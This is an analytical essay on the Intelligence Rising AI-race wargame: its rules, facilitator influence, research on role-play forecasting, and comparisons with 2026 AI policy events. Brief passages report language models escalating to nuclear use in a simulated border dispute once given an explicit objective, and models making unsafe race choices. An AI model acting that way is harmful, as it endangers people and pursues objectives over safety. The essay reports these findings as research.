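| 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 6 | 0 | 4 |

When the end of the game is hidden, a team that cheats always has to expect about four more turns of retaliation. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same rule in a simple AI race game. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of ending after each one, so no player can know that the current round is the last.

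A known end also discourages waiting. If one more turn of work would raise a system's chance of being safe from 60% to 90%, even a company with no rivals nearby does better to wait only if its chance of getting another turn is above two thirds. In a game of four to six turns, that chance is exactly two thirds after turn four and one half after turn five. A company that is ready to deploy in the fifth turn would therefore do better to deploy at once, unless the facilitator promised another turn.

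The timing of the reported behaviour fits this explanation, since companies cut corners on safety mostly in the endgame and hurried late agreements often break down. But the endgame is also when RTAI is close, and companies would be just as tempted to reach it first if the game could go on for another ten turns. In games with a known end, both causes are present at the same time, so the timing can't separate them.

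Whether real companies face anything like a last turn depends on what happens after RTAI. If the first company to deploy it gained a permanent advantage, its rivals could no longer punish it for breaking a promise, and deployment would be a last turn for everyone. A company about to run out of money might also stop worrying about its reputation. But real companies don't know when such a moment will come. If several of them reached similar capabilities gradually, as in the CAIS version of RTAI, they would go on dealing with the same regulators, courts, customers and researchers, with no fixed end like the game's.

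### Facilitators as players

Downes-Martin (2013), in *Adjudication*, argues that common ways of judging wargames become unreliable when a game explores new problems with little experience or data to draw on. One cause is treating the people who judge the moves as impartial controllers when they are in fact dominant players. The other is designing the game so that its main output is the players' decisions. Both concerns apply to Intelligence Rising because nobody has experience with RTAI, the facilitator decides the results of most policy actions, and the facilitator study is largely about the players' decisions.

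The 2021 game shows how a facilitator can affect those decisions as well as their results. When Alphabet started working towards AGI, the player running China at first considered only anonymous cyber attacks. The facilitator mentioned in a private call that other countries would condone military force, and China then attacked Alphabet's headquarters. The remark may have been a reasonable judgement about world politics, but an observer who saw only the attack would have thought the escalation was entirely the player's idea.

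Gruetzemacher and colleagues helped to design the game, ran it and wrote the paper, and they acknowledge that they push narratives in particular directions "both explicitly and implicitly". They are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation, and they recruit new facilitators through their professional networks. Someone who had worked in a company's legal department or a Chinese ministry might judge the same moves differently.

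The facilitator influences some patterns more than others. A company team decides where its researchers go, so a facilitator can lead it to neglect safety only indirectly, through what they emphasise or by having an outside company make a breakthrough. Nationalisation depends much more on the facilitator, who chooses whether a US government has to overcome Congress and a legal challenge. If a facilitator skipped those checks, the difference between the US and Chinese blocs could shrink a good deal.

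### Safety-minded players in company roles

Most groups found the game through word of mouth, so the players tended to be people interested in AI strategy and AI risk. All five conference games took place at effective altruism conferences, and the facilitators describe that community as very aware of AI risks. In at least 25 of the 43 games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

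One could argue that the selection of players makes the findings stronger. If people who worry about AI still put off safety work and usually deploy without waiting, less worried people would presumably be at least as reckless. On this view, ordinary executives would behave less carefully than the players in the reported games.

However, players are meant to act as their company would, not as they would themselves. According to the slides, they should embody the character, and CSER describes the game as a way to experience the "highly competitive environment of AI development". People who worry about AI often do so because they expect companies to race. A player's concern about safety could therefore lead them to portray a reckless company, and the company's behavior would then mostly reflect what the player already believed.

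Facilitators observed that players portray companies as less responsible about safety than governments. Players of companies and governments come from the same groups and have the same victory conditions, so personal concern about AI can't easily explain the difference. Expectations about the roles could explain it, though companies' larger research capacity might too.

The 2021 game also provides evidence against this. The US player had championed the agreement to slow down, but agreed to overlook a breach of it as soon as China came close to winning. The player later found it "unnerving" how easily a small chance of victory had outweighed the wish to cooperate. The player seems to have changed course under the pressure of the game, rather than acting out a plan to be reckless.

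Playing a role can change people's judgement even when they don't intend to act it out. Avin and colleagues cite a 1961 experiment by Cyert, March and Starbuck in which people given the same data made significantly different forecasts depending on their assigned role. But they also cite Green, Graefe and Armstrong, who found that groups acting out a conflict predicted the real decisions much more accurately than people who only tried to imagine themselves in the other side's position. Role expectations can therefore be a source of knowledge as well as bias, if players understand the role.

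That is a problem for company teams, since many players know little about what a technology CEO does. Alphabet's player in 2021 first tried to work out how the company would make decisions, and concluded that it would use its strengths to gather resources and grow. This guess is sensible but leaves out the shareholders, lawyers, unhappy employees and existing customers that a real CEO deals with. A player who knows so little about the job will probably rely on the victory conditions and the technology tree to decide what to do, so the company will behave more as the rules reward.

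Chinese companies are even harder to portray. Of the 35 groups with a listed location, 34 were in Europe or the United States and one was in Singapore. When two teams sit together and play China and Tencent as a single actor, they may be right about how such a company would behave, but their agreement is weak evidence because they have probably read similar things about China. The player who led China in 2021 suspected that they had focused too much on influence abroad, and that real Chinese politicians care more about keeping their positions at home.

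### Incentives that real developers may share

The patterns would be most informative if real companies faced the same incentives. They may not, since an AI catastrophe would harm everyone, including the company that caused it, and that should make companies more careful. But *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which players race "undeterred", however large the catastrophe.

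A simplified version shows why. Suppose a system has a chance p of being safe. Alphabet values a safe win of its own at W and a safe win by its rival at L, and it would lose C in a catastrophe.

- If Alphabet deploys first, it can expect pW − (1 − p)C.
- If an equally risky rival deploys first, Alphabet can expect pL − (1 − p)C.

The difference is p(W − L). The harm from the catastrophe, C, cancels out, so Alphabet prefers to deploy first whenever it values its own win more than its rival's, however large C is.

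This result depends on somebody deploying an equally risky system whatever Alphabet does. If waiting makes the system safer, or if holding back means one risky system is deployed instead of two, C no longer drops out and a large enough catastrophe makes waiting the better choice. Both can happen in Intelligence Rising, because teams can do more safety work and each deployed system gets its own safety check. Its players therefore have more reason to hold back than the players in the model. Some did hold back, either by pausing before RTAI or, as China did in the 2021 game, by validating a system for years before fully deploying it.

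*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that real actors gain by racing at all. It rejects the view that racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, as in a prisoner's dilemma, arguing that the benefits of winning may be smaller than they look and that racing makes the other side more likely to race. This is difficult to explore in Intelligence Rising because the rules settle in advance how much winning is worth. A team that builds safe RTAI wins the game, whereas a real company could build it and still gain less than it hoped.

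*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* describes an experiment with human players that removes some of the other explanations. It had no facilitator, and players never knew which round was the last. They still often chose unsafe development, even when it could carry a 90% risk of losing everything they had earned. Other things being equal, the odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high when the rival's last move had been unsafe. Players' willingness to take risks, which the researchers measured separately, didn't predict their choices.

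However, the experimenters also built in a strong reward for getting ahead. In the payoffs given by Pham and colleagues, who reproduce the same game, two companies that always develop safely over nine rounds each expect 59 points, including half of a 100-point prize. If one of them makes a single unsafe choice, it wins the whole prize and expects about 99 points, even at the highest level of risk. The experiment supports the idea that competition itself can produce unsafe choices, but it can't show whether real companies have as much to gain from a small lead.

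### How directly the rules produce each pattern

The table puts the four patterns in order, starting with the one that owes most to the rules.

| Pattern | What the rules contribute | What they leave to the people |
|---|---|---|
| Companies race each other | Scarce talent, research every turn and victory by outscoring rivals | Whether to publish research and how strongly to react to a rival |
| Companies put off safety work | Safety and capabilities need the same researchers, and time is short | Whether to take the shared risk of losing seriously |
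| Agreements between rivals break down | Checking compliance uses scarce actions, and no victory is shared | Whether to sign, cheat or forgive |
| Companies ally with their own governments | Allies can pool actions and resources | Which government to join, and how closely |

The game nearly needs a race to work, so the fact that one appears is, on its own, fairly weak evidence about the players. How they respond to the race is more informative. The rules explain less of the tendency to put off safety work, because they give players reasons both to delay it and to do it. Safety work uses up resources, but everyone loses if it fails.

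The alliances are the pattern that depends least on the rules. Company teams decide for themselves whether to approach a government. In the exercise behind RAND's *Infinite Potential*, by contrast, the designers announced in the second turn that a leading US AI company had asked for government support. Even so, the alliances aren't necessarily a good guide to how real companies would behave, because they depend heavily on what players believe about China and the United States and on how facilitators handle nationalisation.

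### Comparisons that would separate the explanations

Hiding the end date would be the simplest change to test. The facilitator could roll a die after each turn from the fourth onwards and end the game on a 1, with no limit on the number of turns. If companies then did more safety work when RTAI was close, the known end had probably contributed to the rushing. If they rushed as much as before, the prize would be a better explanation. The existing race experiment doesn't test this because every pair of players had an uncertain end.

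Changing the victory conditions would test how much of the rivalry they create. Some groups could play with a shared victory for all teams that survive a safe transition to RTAI, and others with the usual conditions. League and Dawson ran a similar comparison in a different wargame, with AI models playing two nuclear powers in a border dispute. In the first two versions, the players set their own goals and found ways to avoid war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. In the third, that side had an explicit objective to resolve the dispute on its terms, and the players used nuclear weapons. Each version was run only a few times, and AI models may respond to a stated objective more literally than people do. Still, the results are a good reason to suspect that victory conditions can matter a great deal.

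Role expectations need a different test, in which players face the same position either as Alphabet or as an unnamed organisation with identical resources. Players could also write down beforehand how they expect the company to behave and what they would do in its place. Pham and colleagues did something similar with language models. They gave some models a description of an executive who was cooperative, adversarial, or more or less risk-averse, and gave others a neutral sentence of the same length. In races with three to five players, the relationship between a model's rank and its unsafe choices could change with the description, but it also differed between models. Presenting the same game differently could also change the models' later choices. The researchers don't treat the models as substitutes for human players, so their results can't show how much a role description changes what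 people do.

To check the facilitators' influence, several people who hadn't helped to design Intelligence Rising could read the moves from an old turn and separately decide what should happen. If they disagreed widely about a nationalisation attempt, its usual result in the game would be better evidence about the facilitators than about companies. A more structured procedure could also help in live games. *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery* describes one in which opponents argue against a proposed move, a referee assigns it a probability of success, and a dice roll decides whether it succeeds. The referee still has a lot of influence, but has to state a probability that others can challenge.

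These tests would need many games. If companies neglected safety in 80% of endgames with a known end and in 50% with a hidden one, researchers would need about 39 games of each kind, almost as many as the facilitators ran in four years. That would give them an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. It would take less time to give many groups the same saved endgame position and have them play only one or two turns, but players who hadn't spent hours building their company might find it easier to wait.

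The facilitator study left out the policy-tree games, whose rules include ways of governing AI. Comparing them with standard games could be a first test of how much the rules matter, and the data may already exist. If companies raced less in the policy-tree games, or governments acted earlier, the rules would look more important. The comparison would be imperfect because the policy tree was introduced in 2023, after ChatGPT had changed what players knew about AI, so the standard games should ideally come from the same period. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

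## What the published analyses claim, and what events since can show

The facilitators describe what players did in their 43 games, but they also make claims about what could happen in the real world, what companies and governments will probably do, and what governments ought to do. The games are much better evidence of how players behave and what could happen than of what real companies will do or which policies are good.

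### Four kinds of claim

The table sorts some of the main statements by Gruetzemacher and colleagues according to the evidence they would need.

| Kind of claim | Example | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| What happened in games | No team delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns | Good records of the games |
| What could happen | A state that is behind could launch a catastrophic attack before its rival deploys RTAI | A story in which every step is believable |
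| What real actors will do | Labs and states are unlikely to contribute equally to safety | Evidence from real actors, or a method with a good forecasting record |
| What governments should do | Explore nationalisation early | Forecasts, plus a judgement about costs and values |

Some statements could be about either the games or the real world. For example, the facilitators conclude that good outcomes "almost always require coordination" between actors with strong incentives to compete. This may well be right about the games, but it is much less secure as a claim about the world, because facilitators and dice decided how the games ended.

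Teams sometimes took strong action on AI safety early in a game and then lost interest. The facilitators infer directly from this that the attention the US, UK and EU governments gave to AI risk after ChatGPT may not last either.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed Intelligence Rising primarily for teaching, but call it "nonetheless useful for exploring plausible futures". This is a modest claim, since a plausible future can still be very unlikely. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Avin (2024) likewise presents role-play as a way for people to explore possible futures together, and warns that it depends strongly on the available expertise and facilitation. He thinks expert surveys are best read as evidence of what people currently believe, and it seems sensible to read the games the same way.

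### The advice on nationalisation

Gruetzemacher and colleagues recommend that governments consider strict regulation even before there is scientific consensus or compelling evidence of harm, and consider extending it to chipmakers and to states' own AI research. Because regulation may not be enough, they also recommend exploring nationalisation early, so that governments don't have to rush it later. Nationalisation in the United States might require using the Defense Production Act or passing a new federal law.

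Advice to prepare for something needs less evidence than advice to do it. Suppose planning for a takeover costs $1 million, and a badly planned emergency takeover would cost $50 million more than a well-planned one. Planning is then worthwhile if the chance of an emergency takeover is above 2%. Nobody can estimate that chance from the games, but playing them may persuade someone who had never considered an emergency takeover that one could happen.

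This calculation leaves out the risk of misuse. The facilitators want the option to be available "with very short notice", but a power that a government can use quickly is also easier to abuse. If having it ready raised the chance of a harmful takeover by one percentage point, and such a takeover did 100 units of harm, the threshold would double to 4%. The facilitators ask for "ample safeguards" and for plans that address companies' concerns, but they don't describe either.

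The games provide much weaker support for the idea that nationalisation would make AI safer. The evidence comes from a small number of games and depends on how facilitators rule on takeovers and how carefully players portray the Chinese government.

### How Axios reported the study

In March 2025, Axios made a stronger claim than the facilitators had, writing that the project "validates growing alarm" that runaway competition will lead to reckless adoption of unsafe technologies. The games could validate that alarm only if they were evidence about real companies. Many of the players were already worried about AI before they played, so their games mostly show that the worry makes a coherent story.

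The facilitators are partly responsible for this reading, because they offer policymakers "valuable foresight" in their abstract. But the same Axios article also reports the study's conclusion that AI can take "wildly diverging paths", which is closer to what the games can support.

### Does role-play predict real decisions?

A better argument for treating the games as forecasts is based on experiments in which people acted out real conflicts. Avin and colleagues relied on it in 2020 when they made the case for an AI role-play.

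Armstrong (2001), in *Role Playing*, describes the usual design. Four people came to an 80-minute session and split into two pairs, each representing one side of a real conflict. In most cases Armstrong had disguised a past conflict so that nobody would recognise it. The pairs had 20 minutes to read and prepare, then met and negotiated until they agreed or ran out of time. Each person then read a short list of possible decisions and chose the one they had reached, or would probably have reached with more time. Armstrong treated these answers as forecasts and compared them with the real decision. Other participants only read about the conflict and predicted the result.

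Across five situations, 56% of the role-players' 143 predictions were right, compared with 16% of the other participants' 172. Guessing would have been right about a quarter of the time. One of the five, a 1982 pay dispute in American football, was still unresolved when the sessions took place. In that case, 60% of the role-play forecasts were for a strike, against only 27% of the other participants' forecasts. Armstrong's forecast of a strike appeared in a newspaper that July, well before the players walked out.

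In another of Armstrong's cases, groups played the board of Upjohn, a drug company, after medical scientists had unanimously found that one of its drugs should come off the market. None of the 83 groups withdrew the drug, and 76% decided to keep selling it and fight a ban, which is what Upjohn did. When Armstrong asked 71 people what they would do as individuals, only 2% chose that option. So people playing a company can behave far less responsibly than they would as themselves and still portray the company accurately.

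*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) then compared role-play with the forecasts of 21 game theorists and found role-play more accurate. Critics suggested that the conflicts might have put the game theorists at a disadvantage. Green replied in *Embroiled in a conflict* (2002) that the criticisms didn't threaten his conclusion. He later added three conflicts of kinds that game theorists had tried to forecast: a dispute over an employee's pay grade, a telecoms takeover, and a confrontation between Iraq and Syria over Euphrates water. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) reports the combined results for eight conflicts.

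| Method | Forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | None | 28% |
| Students using their own judgement | 354 | 31% |
| Game theorists | 101 | 31% |
| Students acting out the conflict | 105 | 62% |

Taking the most common role-play result for each conflict gave the right answer for seven of the eight.

The accuracy of role-playing seems to come from acting out the conflict. In a later study of nine conflicts, *Role Thinking*, Green and Armstrong asked people to put themselves in each party's position without acting it out. Naval postgraduate students' forecasts were right 31% of the time and less experienced students' 33%, compared with 60% for groups that played the roles.

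These differences are large, but they come from a handful of conflicts, most of which had already ended when the researchers chose them. Armstrong acknowledges that choosing conflicts this way may favour cases that surprised experts. Green also compiled most of the lists of possible decisions after the conflicts had ended, and he found no evidence that the game theorists had built formal models. Independent checks seem scarce. In 2005, Green could find no research comparing the accuracy of these methods except his own and Armstrong's.

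### Why AI development is a harder case

Avin and colleagues list conditions that make role-play suitable, including two from Armstrong: large expected changes and conflict between the decision-makers. Intelligence Rising meets both, but the list omits another of Armstrong's conditions, that role-play works best with only a few interacting parties, ideally two.

Armstrong's example is a series of mock conventions at Washington and Lee University, where students played the many state delegations and interest groups that choose a US presidential candidate. From 1936, when opinion polls became available, to 1984, the conventions and the polls each picked the right candidate eight times out of twelve. Intelligence Rising has only four or five teams, which makes it easier to play, but real AI development involves many more parties.

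The experiments also tested predictions of single decisions, each with three to six possible answers. A game of Intelligence Rising covers ten years or more, and each decision changes the next. If role-play predicted each of six decisions in a story correctly 62% of the time, independently of the others, it would get the whole sequence right about 6% of the time (0.62^6). Predicting a broad pattern such as racing doesn't require getting every step right, so it could be much more reliable than predicting any particular story.

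Armstrong recommends running about ten sessions on the same situation, half of them using a second description of it, and treating the share of sessions that reach a decision as its forecast probability. The 43 games differ from this method too, because they started from similar positions but soon diverged. Avin and colleagues also value unlikely "edge-case" scenarios, which are useful for exploring surprises but bad for estimating what usually happens.

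Armstrong found little evidence that it matters much who plays each role, and students did well in the experiments. This weakens the common objection to the games that few players have ever run a technology company. But the students had a written account of the parties, their goals and the dispute, and nobody can write an equally reliable account of the situation just before RTAI.

### What would count for or against each pattern

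Comparing the patterns with real events is a more direct test, but matches are easy to find in hindsight. If a year has 20 prominent AI events, and each has a 10% chance of resembling a given pattern by coincidence, the chance of at least one match is 88%. For a single event named in advance, the chance of a coincidental match would be only 10%.

A match between the game and a later event is also weak evidence if people would have expected the event anyway. Companies were already competing over AI when the designers wrote the first rules, with DeepMind in mind. Anyone following the news in 2019 could have predicted that this competition would continue, so its continuation adds little support for the game.

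In an October 2024 preprint, the facilitators warned that a change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually disrupts trust and agreements. Such a change followed the November election, and in March 2025 Gruetzemacher told Axios that the new government was already affecting the AI race. But they didn't specify in the preprint which agreements would suffer or by when, so it is hard to say what would have counted as a failed prediction.

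For the four patterns of company behaviour, reasonable criteria might look like this:

| Pattern | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Companies race | A company keeps releasing stronger systems after saying that development is too fast | A leading company slows down alone, or several do so together |
| Companies put off safety work | Safeguards arrive after the systems that need them | A company holds back a finished system over safety without an order to do so |
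| Companies ally with their own governments | Joint projects, or cooperation in return for resources or favourable rules | A government acts against its own leading company |
| Rivals coordinate only on cheap steps, or break agreements | Agreements that cost little, or defections | Rivals accept costly limits and keep them |

These criteria make it harder to pick convenient matches but don't prevent it, because anyone who sets them in December 2026 already knows what has happened.

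### The patterns and the events of 2026

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for AI development to slow down. The December 2026 Axios article *AI leaders beg* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him. Two months later Anthropic announced new models in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, and OpenAI did the same in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

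By the criteria above, this is slight evidence for the racing pattern. Amodei had not promised that Anthropic would slow down alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he opposed a general pause and proposed laws that would bind all the leading developers. This resembles the facilitators' observation that companies avoid bearing the burden of safety alone. But David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. The events so far fit either motive, reluctance to act alone on safety or a desire for favorable rules.

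The evidence on safety work is mixed. OpenAI was late to monitor its reinforcement learning runs, as the pattern would suggest. It was not monitoring them when METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, began testing how OpenAI watched its own AI agents (*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, October 2026). OpenAI reported that October, in *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, that it now monitored all such runs for its most capable models.

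Anthropic's November release suggests the opposite. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but only Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, is generally available. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for Mythos. The company therefore held back part of what it had built, an option that a choice between deploying and waiting leaves out.

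Amodei proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A team that waits a turn in Intelligence Rising gives up two years, at least eight times as long. Players' refusal to wait that long is weak evidence of whether a real company would accept a delay of two or three months.

The clearest mismatch concerns alliances with governments. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company could not restore until 1 July (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, October 2026). OpenAI was more cooperative and initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

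In the game, a US government that wants control over a company usually seeks a partnership or attempts a takeover. In June the real US government gained considerable control over a release without taking ownership. It also moved faster than governments usually do in the game, where a 19-day withdrawal would begin and end within a single turn.

Real events match the reported pattern most closely on coordination. On 29 September 2026, companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the law firm Arnold & Porter describes in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. As in the reported pattern, the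 government led the process, the steps are fairly cheap, and none of them requires a company to give up its lead. However, the agreement to hire auditors goes further than most games did, since players rarely made audits a priority.

### What the game did not anticipate

Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge several misses. The company players in their game were large, established firms, and outside start-ups appeared only as occasional shocks, but start-ups went on to build many of the best systems. The designers had included Microsoft mainly because of its $1 billion investment in OpenAI in 2019, and assumed that the partnership would last. They expected AI products to become hugely popular but did not foresee ChatGPT specifically. They also found it difficult to represent companies that released their models openly, such as Meta and Mistral.

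Another gap in Intelligence Rising is that the rules give researchers no say in what their company does, although a facilitator could invent a staff revolt. In July 2026, more than 1,100 people who worked at AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

Players' expectations can also keep a possible future out of the game. They often objected to a scenario in which one company became rich enough to "capture the future". The facilitators think the objection may have been realistic, but they also mention the East India Company as a precedent for the scenario. If players reject a scenario because it seems strange, its absence from the games isn't evidence that it's unlikely.

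The accord's deadlines have not yet passed, so researchers could use it to test forecasts made in advance, which would be better than matching game results to events afterwards. The companies have until 31 December to hire auditors, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Researchers could run ten short role-plays between a company and the White House, with a fixed list of possible results, and publish the forecast before each deadline. Gruetzemacher and colleagues already think narrower games may be more useful to policymakers, and a game about one decision would be much closer to the experiments in which role-play did well.
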